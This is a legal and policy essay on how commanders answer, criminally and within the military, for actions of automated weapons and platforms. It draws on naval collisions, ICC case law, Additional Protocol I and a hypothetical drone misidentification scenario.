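# Command responsibility on automated military platforms: keeping AI-driven actions deliberate

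## What it means for a commander to answer for an automated platform

An automated platform is a ship, aircraft, vehicle or weapon battery in which software does tasks that crew used to do, such as steering, monitoring sensors, picking out targets or firing. Under military custom and the law of armed conflict (the international rules on conduct in war, also called international humanitarian law), a human commander is still expected to answer for what the platform does. Researchers at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2022) wrote that it was undisputed that people must keep responsibility for autonomous weapons, because nobody can hold a machine accountable for breaking that law. They added that the policy debate had focused much less on how to hold those people responsible in practice.

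One response is to require that every AI-driven action trace back to a decision that a person with authority made knowingly and can answer for. Meanwhile, armed forces are reorganising around the technology. Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in October 2026. Guidance on setting it up followed two months later, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

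### Delegation and the duty to answer

A chain of command is the line of authority from a state's political leaders, through successive commanders, to the people who carry out orders. In the United States, the president holds command authority under the Constitution and delegates part of it, while Congress makes rules for the forces by statute, as an article in Small Wars Journal explains. Officers can delegate only authority they hold, and only as far as law and regulations permit. For example, a ship's captain hands the watch to an officer of the deck, who may then order changes of course and speed while the captain sleeps.

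A captain who delegates a task and the authority to perform it still has to answer for how it goes. US Navy regulations (*The Commanding Officer*, Code of Federal Regulations) call the captain's responsibility for the ship "absolute" and let the captain delegate authority "for the execution of details". The same clause, as quoted in *The Culture of Command* (Pyle, 2019), adds that delegation in no way relieves the captain of continued responsibility for the safety, well-being and efficiency of the entire command.

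The captain is held accountable because the captain approves who stands watch, oversees their training and sets the circumstances in which they must call for help. The junior officer on the bridge controls very little of this. If accountability passed down with the task, a commander could escape the consequences of poor training or a reckless plan by delegating the work, and an inquiry would stop at the person with the least power to have prevented the harm. Pyle, a US Navy lawyer, also gives a moral reason, which he takes from the military lawyer Michael Smidt. Society grants commanders unusual authority over people and destructive weapons, and relies on them to control both. The journalist Vermont Royster, whom Pyle quotes, admitted in 1952 that the rule was cruel to well-intentioned officers, but defended it because crews stop trusting leaders who feel they are beyond accountability.

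### Criminal liability and military accountability

"Command responsibility" has two meanings, and much confusion about machines comes from mixing them. In international law, it is a commander's criminal liability for failing to prevent or punish crimes by forces under that commander's control. The second meaning, command accountability, is the wider military duty to answer to superiors for everything a unit does, whether or not a crime occurred. Pyle calls this "responsibility of command". Courts enforce criminal liability, while superiors can enforce the wider duty by relieving an officer of command, and they need only say that they have lost confidence in the officer.

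Pyle's main case is the collision between the destroyer USS Fitzgerald and the merchant ship ACX Crystal near Japan on 17 June 2017, which killed seven sailors. The Fitzgerald was crossing shipping lanes in the early hours while its captain slept. The officer of the deck and a junior colleague misidentified the ACX Crystal, decided not to change course, and recognised the danger about a minute before the collision. The officer of the deck had not called the captain, although Navy procedures required it. The Navy still relieved the captain, along with commanders at three higher levels. It also brought court-martial charges against the captain, then dropped them for reasons unrelated to their substance.

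None of this was command responsibility in the international sense, because no subordinate had committed a war crime. The charges were brought under domestic military law and concerned the captain's own alleged failings, such as inadequate oversight of the watch. The captain was not convicted but still lost command of the ship. A commander can be held accountable in this way without having caused the accident, and before anyone has established the cause. The U.S. Navy (2026) relieved the captain of the destroyer USS Truxtun eleven days after it hit a supply ship on 11 February 2026, while the cause was still under investigation.

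A collision a year earlier is a weaker example of a captain answering for other people's mistakes, because investigators also faulted the captain himself. The aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman struck a merchant ship near Port Said on 12 February 2025. Its captain had gone to rest, leaving orders to call him if any vessel came within 1,000 yards. According to The Maritime Executive's *USN Reports on Incidents During Truman’s Deployment Citing Human Errors*, the carrier was moving much faster than ordered and the officer of the deck failed to alert the captain as ships closed in. In its published summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), U.S. Fleet Forces Command blamed the bridge team for failing to navigate safely. But the full investigation also found that the captain had "abdicated his responsibility" for safe navigation to subordinates, as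 The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) reported. A commander may therefore delegate the watch but must keep overseeing it.

Pyle asks what would change if software had been steering Fitzgerald. Suppose the captain, as regulations allow, leaves an automated system engaged and goes to bed, and the system misidentifies the Crystal and holds course. Critics would say that punishing the captain is less fair in this case, since a captain shapes sailors through training and trust but may have almost no influence over how software behaves. Pyle quotes the philosopher Alex Leveringhaus, who argues further that command responsibility governs relations between people, and that a machine neither holds authority nor obeys it. Pyle replies that software is more predictable than a tired or disobedient officer, so a captain who answers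 for the officer should also answer for the software.

That reply works well for a conventional autopilot but is weaker for systems that learn. Pyle concedes that learning could lead to outcomes nobody could reasonably foresee. Pyle's position also has limits. A commander whose superiors insisted on using the machine despite the commander's objection may bear less of the blame, and proof that the machine erred will almost certainly not be enough to convict anyone.

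Navies already apply the ordinary rule to simple automation. The New Zealand navy ship HMNZS Manawanui ran aground and sank off Samoa in 2024. It was still on autopilot and kept heading for land, but the crew mistook its failure to respond for a thruster fault. According to the New Zealand Defence Force's *Details from interim Court of Inquiry report into HMNZS Manawanui incident released*, standard procedures should have prompted the crew to check that the ship was under manual control, but nobody did. ABC News' *Crew mistakes caused the sinking of a New Zealand navy ship* reported that the navy's chief expected three people to face a disciplinary process: the officer controlling the ship, that officer's supervisor and the commanding officer.

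### What software does on a platform

A platform's functions can be automated separately. Navigation software holds a course or plans a route. Sensing software detects and tracks objects, and target recognition software classifies them, for example as tanks or radars. Weapon release is the firing itself. A ship can navigate automatically while people make every decision to fire. It can also fire automatically while people steer. The US Navy's Close-In Weapon System, a gun for last-moment defence, will fire by itself if the crew has set it to do so and a target meets a list of criteria.

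An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action. (An engagement is one use of a weapon against one target or group of targets.) This definition is close to the Pentagon's, which Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) compares with related terms. In the Pentagon's vocabulary, a semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. An operator-supervised weapon selects and engages targets by itself while an operator watches and can intervene.

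Academic writers more often use the terms "human in the loop", meaning a person must approve each engagement, and "human on the loop", meaning a person watches and can stop engagements. These terms match the semi-autonomous and operator-supervised categories only roughly. For example, an operator who selects a whole formation of tanks for a semi-autonomous weapon makes one choice that covers several engagements, without approving each one.

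The same weapon can fall into different categories depending on how forces use it. Anduril, a US arms maker, markets its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, and the drone can fly an entire mission by itself. But its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must make the final call on each target, so forces have reportedly used it with a human in the loop. A weapon's age does not indicate its category, since Israel's Harpy drone was already finding and destroying enemy radars without an operator's approval in the early 1990s. Outsiders may be unable to tell afterwards which mode was in use. A 2021 United Nations report led some analysts to conclude that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones had attacked autonomously in Libya, but the manufacturer disputes this.

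A decision-support system is software that recommends targets or courses of action and leaves the decision to people. The policy brief *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* places such systems at different levels of the chain of command and in logistics, recruitment, intelligence and targeting. Normally, a commander or operator must approve a recommendation before it is carried out, as Khachatryan notes in *Military AI Challenges Human Accountability*. This identifies who made the decision, but holding that person accountable is harder if they knew little about the recommendation or had little time to question it.

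### Deliberate action

An action is deliberate if a person with authority knowingly decided on it, either individually or as part of a defined class of actions, and can explain and answer for it. No treaty uses the term in this sense. The requirement that actions be deliberate draws on the rules on attacks in the law of armed conflict, the criminal law on commanders, national directives on autonomous weapons, and military regulations such as those that bind a US Navy captain.

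The words "as one of a defined class" matter most on an automated platform. Suppose a captain expects missile attack during a two-hour passage and sets the defensive gun to fire automatically, within a given arc, at anything that approaches at missile speed. The captain has given advance authorisation, which is a commander's prior decision to allow a defined class of actions within stated limits. Nobody decides to fire at the moment the gun engages an incoming missile, but the firing is still deliberate because the captain chose the class and its limits. It would not be deliberate if the captain did not know the gun was in automatic mode, or if the gun engaged something outside the limits.

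It is harder to say how much a commander must understand to decide "knowingly." Pyle points to the *Tallinn Manual*, in which legal experts set out how international law applies to cyber warfare. Under the manual, commanders do not need deep technical knowledge and may rely to some extent on subordinates who have it, but they must know enough to act reasonably in identifying, preventing or stopping war crimes. For a weapon, this suggests that a captain need not read the code but should know what the system can mistake for a target.

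Armed forces use the phrase "deliberate targeting" in a different sense, for strikes that they plan in advance, as opposed to "dynamic" strikes on targets that appear too late for the plan. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional forum, lists deliberate, dynamic and time-sensitive as three tempos of targeting. A dynamic strike can be a deliberate action if the officer who approves it understands the target and the risk, while a strike planned over several weeks may not be one if everyone involved passed along a machine's suggestion without examining it.

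An AI-driven action is deliberate only if a person has deliberated about it. Software may compare options and choose one, but, as Khachatryan writes, algorithms have no legal personality and cannot form intent or stand before a court.

### Three points at which a person decides

The earliest human decision is whether to field the system. Officials and lawyers judge whether the armed forces may use it, for what purposes and with what settings. Khachatryan wants legal, technical and operational authorities to sign a record of that review and repeat it as the software changes. The reviewers have time and technical evidence, but they cannot foresee the specific place where the weapon will operate. Their decision also affects how much blame is left for others. Pyle argues that a commander should not be liable for predictable mistakes within the risks that society accepted before deployment, which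 leaves policymakers to answer for having accepted those risks.

A commander then activates the system for a mission, choosing the place, the time and the kind of target. With an autonomous weapon, this is the last human decision before the attack. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes an attack near Bakhmut about two years earlier, in which a swarm of ten drones killed at least two combatants. The Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said of the area chosen for the attack: "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead." The person who launches such a swarm decides to attack an area. Whether that decision also covers each person inside depends on what the commander knew about who was there.

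That knowledge can go out of date. Just Security describes a hypothetical brigade that launches a drone swarm at a formation of enemy tanks seen from the air 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. If the drones then search the area for individual tanks and attack them in a way that breaks the law of armed conflict, it is unclear whether the commander who approved the original target is responsible.

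The last opportunity is the decision to approve the engagement itself, when a person can see the actual target and refuse, though possibly with very little time. The Cove's article describes an Australian officer who receives an AI recommendation at 0247 and has ninety seconds to authorise the strike. An ally supplied the model, and an allied intelligence team the officer has never met spent sixteen hours studying the target's movements. The screen shows a confidence of 0.94, and the legal officer has thirty seconds to advise. The officer improvises a few checks and approves. A person can therefore be fully in the loop and still depend almost entirely on work that nobody in the room has examined.

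A platform may be subject to all three decisions or only the first two. The person who knows the most about the software can rarely see the target. The evidence has to show whether these decisions, separately or together, give someone enough knowledge and control to answer for the result.

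## When a commander is criminally liable for what a machine does

Convicting an officer of a war crime takes much more than relieving one of command, because a court must find that the officer did something the law defines as a crime and had a guilty state of mind. Courts have not yet ruled on how these requirements apply when software chose the target. Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, observed that no prosecutor had yet brought a war crimes case over an autonomous weapon or an AI targeting system, so lawyers reason from cases about human troops.

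A prosecutor could charge a commander directly, treating the weapon as the instrument of the commander's own crime, as a rifle would be, or rely on command responsibility. Many lawyers have turned to command responsibility for autonomous weapons because it requires less proof of what the commander intended, but courts and treaty drafters developed it for armies of people.

### From Yamashita to Bemba

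Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) traces the modern doctrine to the 1945 trial of General Tomoyuki Yamashita. Yamashita commanded Japanese forces in the Philippines, where his troops massacred civilians and abused prisoners. He was charged with failing to control his men, and the prosecution did not have to prove that he had ordered the killings. Yamashita answered that the American advance had wrecked his communications and that he had not known of the crimes. A US military commission convicted him, the Supreme Court declined to intervene, and the US Army hanged him in February 1946.

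Critics objected that the commission had come close to punishing Yamashita for his rank alone. In the later High Command case at Nuremberg, American judges required a personal failure by the commander, and treaties have since defined that failure.

Two articles of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, cover command responsibility. Article 87 obliges states to require commanders to prevent breaches of the law, to suppress and report any that occur, and to make sure their troops know the rules. Under Article 86, superiors are not excused from responsibility for a subordinate's breach if they knew of it, or had information that should have led them to that conclusion, and failed to take all feasible measures against it.

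The Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that set up the International Criminal Court (ICC), restated the doctrine in Article 28. The court's main test of it was the case of Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese militia leader whose fighters murdered, raped and pillaged in the Central African Republic in 2002 and 2003. Trial judges convicted Bemba in 2016, but appeals judges acquitted him three to two in 2018. The majority held that the trial judges had not properly considered how hard it was for a distant commander to investigate troops in a foreign country. They also warned against using hindsight to list everything a commander might have done.

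The commander of a drone unit may also be far from the attack. But a working data link can let that commander see the weapon better, and stop it faster, than Bemba could with his fighters. Distance will therefore be a weaker excuse when the link works, and perhaps a stronger one when an enemy jams it.

### What a prosecutor has to prove

Article 28 of the Rome Statute makes a commander criminally liable for crimes committed by forces under their effective control if the commander knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to take necessary and reasonable measures against them. The crimes must also have resulted from the commander's failure to exercise proper control over those forces. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility* (Buchan and Tsagourias, 2020) applies each of these elements to software that attacks computer networks by itself. Most of its reasoning also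 applies to armed drones and automatic guns.

Effective control means "the material ability to prevent or punish criminal conduct". Formal rank creates a presumption of control, which evidence can rebut. The trial judges in Bemba listed signs of control from earlier cases, such as the power to issue orders and have them followed, to send forces into battle and withdraw them, and to discipline or replace people. A commander has several of these powers over a machine. Control is strong when the weapon can attack only listed targets, within a small area and for a short time, and when someone can watch it and call it off. Control weakens when the weapon chooses targets faster than anyone can follow or sends back more data than anyone can read.

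Control can also end at launch. Buchan and Tsagourias give the example of Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged uranium centrifuges at an Iranian site. The site was not connected to the internet, so the people who released the worm could not communicate with it afterwards. Similarly, operators cannot communicate with a drone that has lost its radio link.

Oddly, a careless launch can weaken the case for command responsibility, because the less control a commander keeps after launch, the harder it is to prove effective control. Buchan and Tsagourias respond that a reasonable commander would not deploy a weapon somewhere it is untested, unpredictable or out of control. That is a sensible rule of conduct, but an early ruling in Bemba required effective control at least when the crimes were about to happen. It may therefore be easier to prosecute the launch as the commander's own act. Lieber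 Institute's *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons* (2026) shows how unsettled the role of command responsibility is. It argues that effective control hardly fits weapons that operate independently, but later recommends command responsibility as a key way to hold their users to account.

Knowledge can be actual or imputed. If a weapon reports each target before attacking it, and one report shows that the next target is civilian, a court could infer that the commander knew this before the attack. That inference would be harder if the reports were incomplete or unintelligible, or if the attack followed within a fraction of a second.

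Courts disagree about when to impute knowledge to a commander. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked whether the commander had information that gave notice of crimes. In the Blaškić appeal, it rejected a negligence standard and held that "the knowledge of any kind of risk, however low, does not suffice". *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) points out that, under this holding, a commander does not know what an AI system will do merely by knowing what it can do.

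Article 28 is stricter on commanders. It covers a commander who "knew or, owing to the circumstances at the time, should have known", and ICC judges have read this as a duty to seek out information. Buchan and Tsagourias argue that, on that reading, a commander cannot plead ignorance of technology. A misidentification in training, a technical report of a defect or even a press report could be enough to require further inquiry. So could the release of a software update that improved the weapon's ability to recognise civilian targets, if the commander had not installed it.

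Even this broader standard requires that there was something for the commander to find. Malik and colleagues observe that a system acting at machine speed may give no warning before the harm occurs. Troops who commit atrocities often do so over days or weeks, and reports reach headquarters while there is still time to act. But a weapon can be reliable for months, then encounter an object unlike anything in its tests and kill people within seconds. If nothing in the tests or earlier missions pointed to the error, a reasonable commander would not have known about it.

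A commander must take measures that are appropriate and within the commander's power. With troops, these include training, clear orders, discipline and sometimes delaying an operation. For a machine, Buchan and Tsagourias list testing, limits on area and time, a programmed list of protected targets, protection against tampering and live supervision. They accept that no commander can check every line of code. Nobody can punish software, but the Rome Statute uses the word "repress", which the Bemba trial judges took to include restraining or holding back. A commander could therefore repress a machine's wrongful attacks by having engineers correct the fault, or by withdrawing the weapon until they have.

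Judges have not agreed on what "as a result" requires. In Bemba, some accepted proof that the crimes would not have happened but for the commander's failure, some looked for a high probability of this, and others thought no causal link was necessary. Software makes any such link harder to prove. Bo warns that causation may be impossible to test when nobody can reconstruct how a system reached its output.

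### The missing crime

All of these elements assume that a subordinate committed a crime. War crimes normally require intent or knowledge as well as a prohibited act. A machine cannot form intent, so the elements of a crime may be impossible to establish, as the legal blog Rethinking SLIC explains. If the weapon committed no crime, the commander had no crime to prevent or punish under Article 28.

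The problem does not arise if a person in the unit committed the crime. If an operator deliberately set a drone to hunt civilians and the commander ignored it, the operator would be the subordinate and the drone only a weapon. The case is difficult when everyone meant to attack soldiers but the software selected civilians.

Buchan and Tsagourias argue that command responsibility can still apply because an autonomous weapon within a military command system, like a soldier, receives instructions, acts within limits and makes some choices of its own. When it carries out an order in an unexpected way, they say, it has processed information differently rather than disobeyed, so it remains within the commander's system of control. The commander would not be responsible only if the weapon pursued a goal outside that system.

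The first of two proposed answers to the problem of intent is that a weapon can be "aware" in the legal sense, since its sensors recognise circumstances and its programming predicts what an attack will do. Even if a court accepted this, it would not help in the usual case. If a drone classifies a bus as a tank, then by this definition it was not aware that its target was civilian.

They prefer to treat the "crime" as the prohibited act alone, regardless of the state of mind of whoever carried it out. They note that commanders must act before a crime is complete and need not know who the culprits are. They also argue that a commander who lets a mentally impaired soldier kill civilians is liable even if the soldier's condition rules out a guilty mind. Finally, they see command responsibility as punishment for neglecting a duty. On that view, the commander does not share the killer's guilt,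 so that guilt matters less.

This argument is serious, but by counting a machine's mistake as a crime, it would make the commander liable where the same mistake by a soldier would not. If a soldier honestly mistakes a civilian truck for a tank, the soldier has not committed the crime of intentionally attacking civilians, and the commander is not liable for failing to prevent that crime. The impaired soldier is a poor comparison, because impairment may excuse someone who meant to shoot civilians, while the machine misclassified its target. The court decisions cited for the argument also give it too little support. In Halilović, the Yugoslav tribunal described the doctrine as responsibility for a commander's own omission, but it still tied that responsibility to crimes by subordinates.

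A legislature could make it an offence to fail to supervise a weapon, without requiring that a subordinate committed a crime. That would achieve most of what Buchan and Tsagourias want. A court would struggle to reach the same result by interpretation, because criminal courts are supposed to read offences narrowly.

### Extending the doctrine to AI target selection

*Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes* (Scharf and Bazzy, 2026) applies a similar idea to decision-support systems, which it calls "digital subordinates". Its example is the software that Israel used to recommend targets in Gaza. A commander's duty to train soldiers would become a duty to ensure that the system is properly designed, tested and updated. The duty to intervene would require monitoring the system and having a way to stop it. Because the software decides nothing, the duty to discipline would apply to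 the people behind it.

Scharf and Bazzy would also treat developers, procurement officers and operators as commanders of part of the system, because each can influence which targets appear on a list. Buchan and Tsagourias reject most of this because they think influence over a weapon, however strong, does not amount to effective control. They accept that a programmer could share command in exceptional cases, but not that manufacturers or the officials who approve a weapon for service could. Existing case law favours their narrower view.

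The analogy may also be unnecessary for decision-support systems, because a person approves each strike and a court can examine that human subordinate's conduct. But a prosecutor may lack proof that this person knew the target was civilian. Scharf and Bazzy describe the question as whether relying on faulty machine intelligence was a reasonable mistake of fact, and they concede that "should have known" is hard to prove when a system is opaque. Calling the software a subordinate does not make either problem easier. Their proposal is more useful as a list of what commanders should do before they trust such a system.

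### Charging the commander directly

Direct liability does not require a guilty subordinate. A commander who launches an autonomous weapon to kill civilians commits a war crime, and the weapon's autonomy is no defence. The same applies if the commander knows that civilian deaths will follow in the ordinary course of events. ICC judges have interpreted this standard to mean virtual certainty.

Most accidents with a tested weapon will fall well below that level. The commander may have known an error was possible, or even likely over a long campaign, without being virtually certain that this attack would hit civilians. Recklessness, which means knowingly taking an unjustified risk, could cover such cases. Justice in Conflict lists it with intent and knowledge as a possible basis for liability, and some national legal systems recognise it. But in the Lubanga case, the ICC held that its general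 rule on intent and knowledge does not include recklessness.

Bo expects the law to change as people move from firing weapons to supervising them. Prosecutors would then focus more on failures to act, and on whether the user could foresee and understand the risk of harm. Drawing on the legal scholar Paola Gaeta, Bo also raises a more basic doubt about whether an attack caused by a system's failure counts as the user's act at all.

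Scharf and Bazzy propose accessory liability as another way around the problem. In 2014 the ICC convicted Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader, of contributing to an attack on the village of Bogoro by helping to supply the attackers with weapons. Scharf and Bazzy argue that commanders and developers who knowingly contribute to a high-risk AI system could be liable in the same way, with the software as a "digital co-perpetrator". However, Katanga was convicted under a provision on helping a group with a common criminal purpose, and he knew the attackers meant to commit crimes. If soldiers were using the software to hit lawful targets, there was no such purpose to assist.

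Others would remove the need to prove fault. According to Scharf and Bazzy, who oppose this, Paul Williams and Ryan Westlake tried to base strict liability on the Yugoslav tribunal's broadest form of joint criminal enterprise, under which members of a criminal plan answer for further crimes that were a foreseeable result of it. Scharf and Bazzy note that foreseeability is itself a kind of fault, that the Rome Statute omits the doctrine, and that the court set up to try Khmer Rouge leaders in Cambodia refused to apply it. They add that real strict liability would require new treaty law, which states are unlikely to agree on. It would also punish a careful commander as a war criminal for an accident nobody could have foreseen.

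### Answering to superiors, and making the state pay

Some military lawyers deny that there is any gap, because commanders are already accountable for every weapon and tactic their units use, including AI. They are right that the commander must answer. This accountability also doesn't depend on a subordinate's war crime, since a military court can try an officer for neglect of duty without proving one. The captain of the Fitzgerald faced charges of this kind.

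Military accountability can support the rule that someone must answer for every action, but it does not close the gap in criminal law. It depends on superiors who are willing to act, and those superiors may have approved the weapon or pressed the commander to use it. The victims usually have no say in whether proceedings begin. A reprimand for poor supervision also does not determine whether an attack was a war crime.

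The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has argued that the law of armed conflict has a built-in accountability gap. She proposes holding states responsible for "war torts" (a tort is a civil wrong for which a court can order compensation), with no need to find a guilty individual. Her proposal suits autonomous weapons because a claim could succeed even if everyone in the chain of command had behaved reasonably.

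The Lieber Institute article raises two kinds of objection. The first is that unpredictable machine behaviour is hard to attribute to a state. Malik and colleagues answer this well. Armed forces are organs of the state and their conduct already counts as the state's own, so it does not matter whether a soldier or a program carried out the attack. The practical objection is stronger, because states often have immunity in foreign courts and victims may be unable to obtain classified information about a weapon's design and training data. Even a successful claim would leave open which officer made the decision and whether it was reasonable.

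### Whether the gap is a reason to reject the weapons

Heller (2023) argues that critics compare machines with an idealised soldier who sees clearly and stays calm, when real soldiers are tired, frightened and biased. He expects autonomous weapons eventually to obey the law of armed conflict better than human soldiers do. He also points out that the law already leaves many deaths unpunished. If a normally reliable missile malfunctions, or a soldier sincerely mistakes a vehicle for an enemy tank, nobody has committed a war crime. He argues that the accountability gap created by autonomous weapons would matter only if it were "larger than the ones that currently exist when states use only human soldiers" (quoted in Bo).

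Bo accepts that a gap already exists but not that it is inevitable. Calling something a mistake can hide failures in planning, intelligence and review that someone could have corrected. She also doubts that anyone can compare the two gaps cleanly. Armed forces mostly combine people and software, so an error may begin in the training data, pass through a hurried analyst and end with a commander who trusted both. Reliable figures on human targeting errors are also scarce. Bo fears that courts will either find nobody responsible or blame whoever was nearest. In some aviation accidents, investigators kept focusing on pilots after automation had taken over much of the flying.

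In his rejoinder, *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025), Heller argues that the comparison depends on evidence, and that a state should use an autonomous weapon only where it can show that the weapon complies with the law at least as well as soldiers would. He thinks autonomous weapons could meet this standard fairly soon in the air and at sea, but may never meet it in dense cities. He agrees that people tend to trust machines too much, but adds that they can also ignore a machine's good advice. He says little in the rejoinder about Bo's argument on accountability.

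Heller is right that a gap in criminal liability is not enough to condemn a weapon. If the weapon really killed fewer civilians, it would be a mistake to ban it just so that courts could convict someone. But a lower error rate does not guarantee fewer deaths, because a faster system may carry out many more attacks. It also does not remove the need for responsible decisions. On Heller's own account, someone must show that the weapon is good enough for a particular setting, and a commander must keep it within that setting. A court or a superior can examine those decisions even when no one is criminally liable for the weapon's individual errors.

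### One commander, three decisions

The following invented case shows how much a commander's criminal liability depends on what the commander knew. A brigade commander has drones that search a chosen area for armoured vehicles and attack them without further approval. The army has tested the drones in open country and cleared them for flights of up to two hours there. In each version of the case, a drone mistakes a civilian minibus for a troop carrier and kills the passengers.

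Suppose first that the commander sends the drones over farmland for ninety minutes. Scouts have reported no civilian traffic, and earlier tests and missions have given no sign of this error. The commander controlled the weapon but neither knew nor should have known that it would attack a minibus. The commander also took reasonable measures by staying within the tested limits. Criminal liability is very unlikely, even if a court treats the drone as a subordinate. The commander must still explain the attack to superiors, and the state may owe compensation.

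Now suppose that the commander sends the drones over a town after reading a report of 100 urban trials in which the software made two errors, both times mistaking a civilian vehicle for a military one. That suggests an error rate of about 2 per cent, although with so few trials the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 7 per cent. If it is 2 per cent and errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in ten engagements is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 per cent. That chance would reach 99 per cent after nearly 230 engagements.

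A 2 per cent risk in any one attack is far below virtual certainty, so the ICC would probably not convict the commander of intentionally attacking civilians. Over hundreds of attacks, the commander could be almost sure that some error would occur, without knowing when, but this general knowledge probably would not prove intent to attack the people in this minibus. A national court that recognises recklessness could still convict if it found the risk unjustified, considering the urgency of the mission, the alternatives and how often human crews make the same mistake.

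The report also changes the analysis of command responsibility. Under the Blaškić standard, the defence could argue that knowing of a small general risk was not notice of a crime. Under Article 28, the report should at least have led the commander to ask what went wrong in the two failed trials. If both involved minibuses, the commander could have kept the drones away from bus routes or required a person to approve each attack. The separate duty to take precautions in attack might require this anyway. Doing nothing would look like a failure to take reasonable measures, but the prosecutor would still have to persuade a court that the drone's error was a subordinate's crime.

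In the last version, the drones are back over farmland. At 14:10 an observation post reports that a drone has destroyed a minibus full of civilians. The commander could recall the drones over a working link but leaves them flying. At 14:50 a drone destroys a second minibus. The commander's legal position on the first attack is the same as in the first version, apart from a new duty to report it and have it investigated. Their position on the second attack is far more serious, because they had a specific warning and forty minutes to act.

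The seriousness of the crime depends on what the warning revealed. If engineers had told the commander that the software now classified every minibus as a troop carrier, and minibuses were using the road, further civilian deaths were close to certain. A prosecutor could then charge the commander directly with intentionally attacking civilians. If the first attack looked like an isolated fault, the commander's conduct would be better described as reckless, and the ICC might again have no suitable charge. Buchan and Tsagourias would hold the commander liable in both situations for failing to restrain the weapon. A military court could punish the neglect without deciding whether they are right.

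The minibus, the drone and the mistaken classification are the same in all three cases, so a court can tell them apart only by establishing what the commander knew at each point. International judges infer knowledge from circumstances only when no other reasonable conclusion is available. A record made at the time can establish much of what the commander knew. It should include the software version, the test results the commander had seen, the limits on area, time and targets, and the reasons for accepting the remaining risk. It should also show when each warning arrived and what the commander did next.

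Such a record protects the commander in the first case, since it shows a careful decision within tested limits. In the second, the commander can't deny having seen the test report. In the third, the time of the radio message may be the most important evidence. Commanders could respond by avoiding written warnings, but they would gain less from this under Article 28, which also covers what they should have found out.

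Forces need separate records for the software. The Lieber Institute article recommends automatic logs so that courts can judge whether harm was foreseeable. Scharf and Bazzy warn that investigators may be unable to reconstruct an attack if the system has changed since, so forces would have to preserve the version that was running. Someone outside the chain of command would also need access to these records because, as Malik and colleagues point out, a state can keep all the evidence international law might require and disclose none of it at home.

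## Why the rules on attacks, ships and aircraft require a person who decides

The law of armed conflict sets out what armed forces must do before and during an attack. Most of it is not criminal law, and a state can break it even if no court ever convicts an officer. Two parts of it matter for automated platforms. The rules on attacks place duties on the people who plan and order them, and the rules on warships and military aircraft reserve certain rights, including the right to fight, for platforms under military command.

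### Judgements about a particular attack

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I lists the precautions that armed forces must take when they attack. The main ones fall on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". At the conference that negotiated the protocol, Switzerland and Austria thought only senior commanders could realistically carry out these duties. According to *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026), most states now read the phrase more widely. The British military manual applies it to anyone with some discretion over how to carry out the attack, from commanders-in-chief to single soldiers who open fire on their own initiative. On an automated platform, that could include the commander who launches a weapon and the operator who can call it off.

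These people have to apply three rules. The first, distinction, allows them to attack only combatants and military objectives. An object is a military objective if it contributes effectively to the enemy's military action and destroying it would bring a definite advantage in the circumstances at the time. A tank nearly always qualifies, but a hotel qualifies only while troops are using it. Nobody may attack a soldier who is surrendering or too badly wounded to fight, so a person's status can change within seconds. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, points out that sensors may not be able to tell a soldier laying down a rifle from one about to raise it.

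The proportionality rule prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. Both the harm and the advantage depend on time and place. Destroying a bridge may give a large advantage on the day enemy tanks need to cross it but very little a week later. No formula converts civilian deaths into military advantage, so a person has to judge whether the expected harm would be excessive.

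Precautions are the practical steps that make the other two rules work. Commanders must do everything feasible to check the target and must choose weapons and methods that reduce harm to civilians. They must warn civilians if circumstances permit, and cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian or the harm would be excessive. "Feasible" means practically possible, given both humanitarian and military needs. The ICRC argues that using an autonomous weapon does not excuse a commander from precautions that another weapon would have allowed. If a remotely piloted drone was available and its operator could have seen civilians in time to hold fire, the commander may have been obliged to use it instead.

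The ICRC concludes that people must determine whether an attack is lawful and cannot delegate this to a machine. Article 57 places the duty on people, but Sari argues that it does not restrict the tools they use to perform it. If a person can feasibly check a target more reliably than a machine can, a person must do so, other things being equal. But if a human check would take so long that the military advantage disappeared, a sufficiently capable machine could do all the checking. Both sides accept that the people who launch the weapon remain bound by the rules. The text of Article 57 therefore firmly supports the idea that a person must decide to attack, but gives weaker support to the idea that a person must check every target.

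### One shot or a whole mission

How often a person must decide depends partly on what counts as one attack. Additional Protocol I defines an attack as any violent act against the enemy, whether offensive or defensive, but this definition does not specify where one attack ends and the next begins.

On the narrow reading, each engagement is a separate attack. The wording of Article 57 supports this, because it requires attackers to verify "the objectives to be attacked", meaning the actual people or things they will hit. Sari gives the example of a mobile rocket launcher. Agreement that rocket launchers are military objectives doesn't show that the object in front of a sensor is a launcher and not a lorry. The appeals judges of the Yugoslav tribunal also required a case-by-case assessment in the case of Dragomir Milošević, a Bosnian Serb general who commanded forces besieging Sarajevo. They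 rejected the defence's argument, which relied on the character of the zones under attack. The narrow reading also prevents a commander from offsetting one strike that kills far too many civilians against several that kill none.

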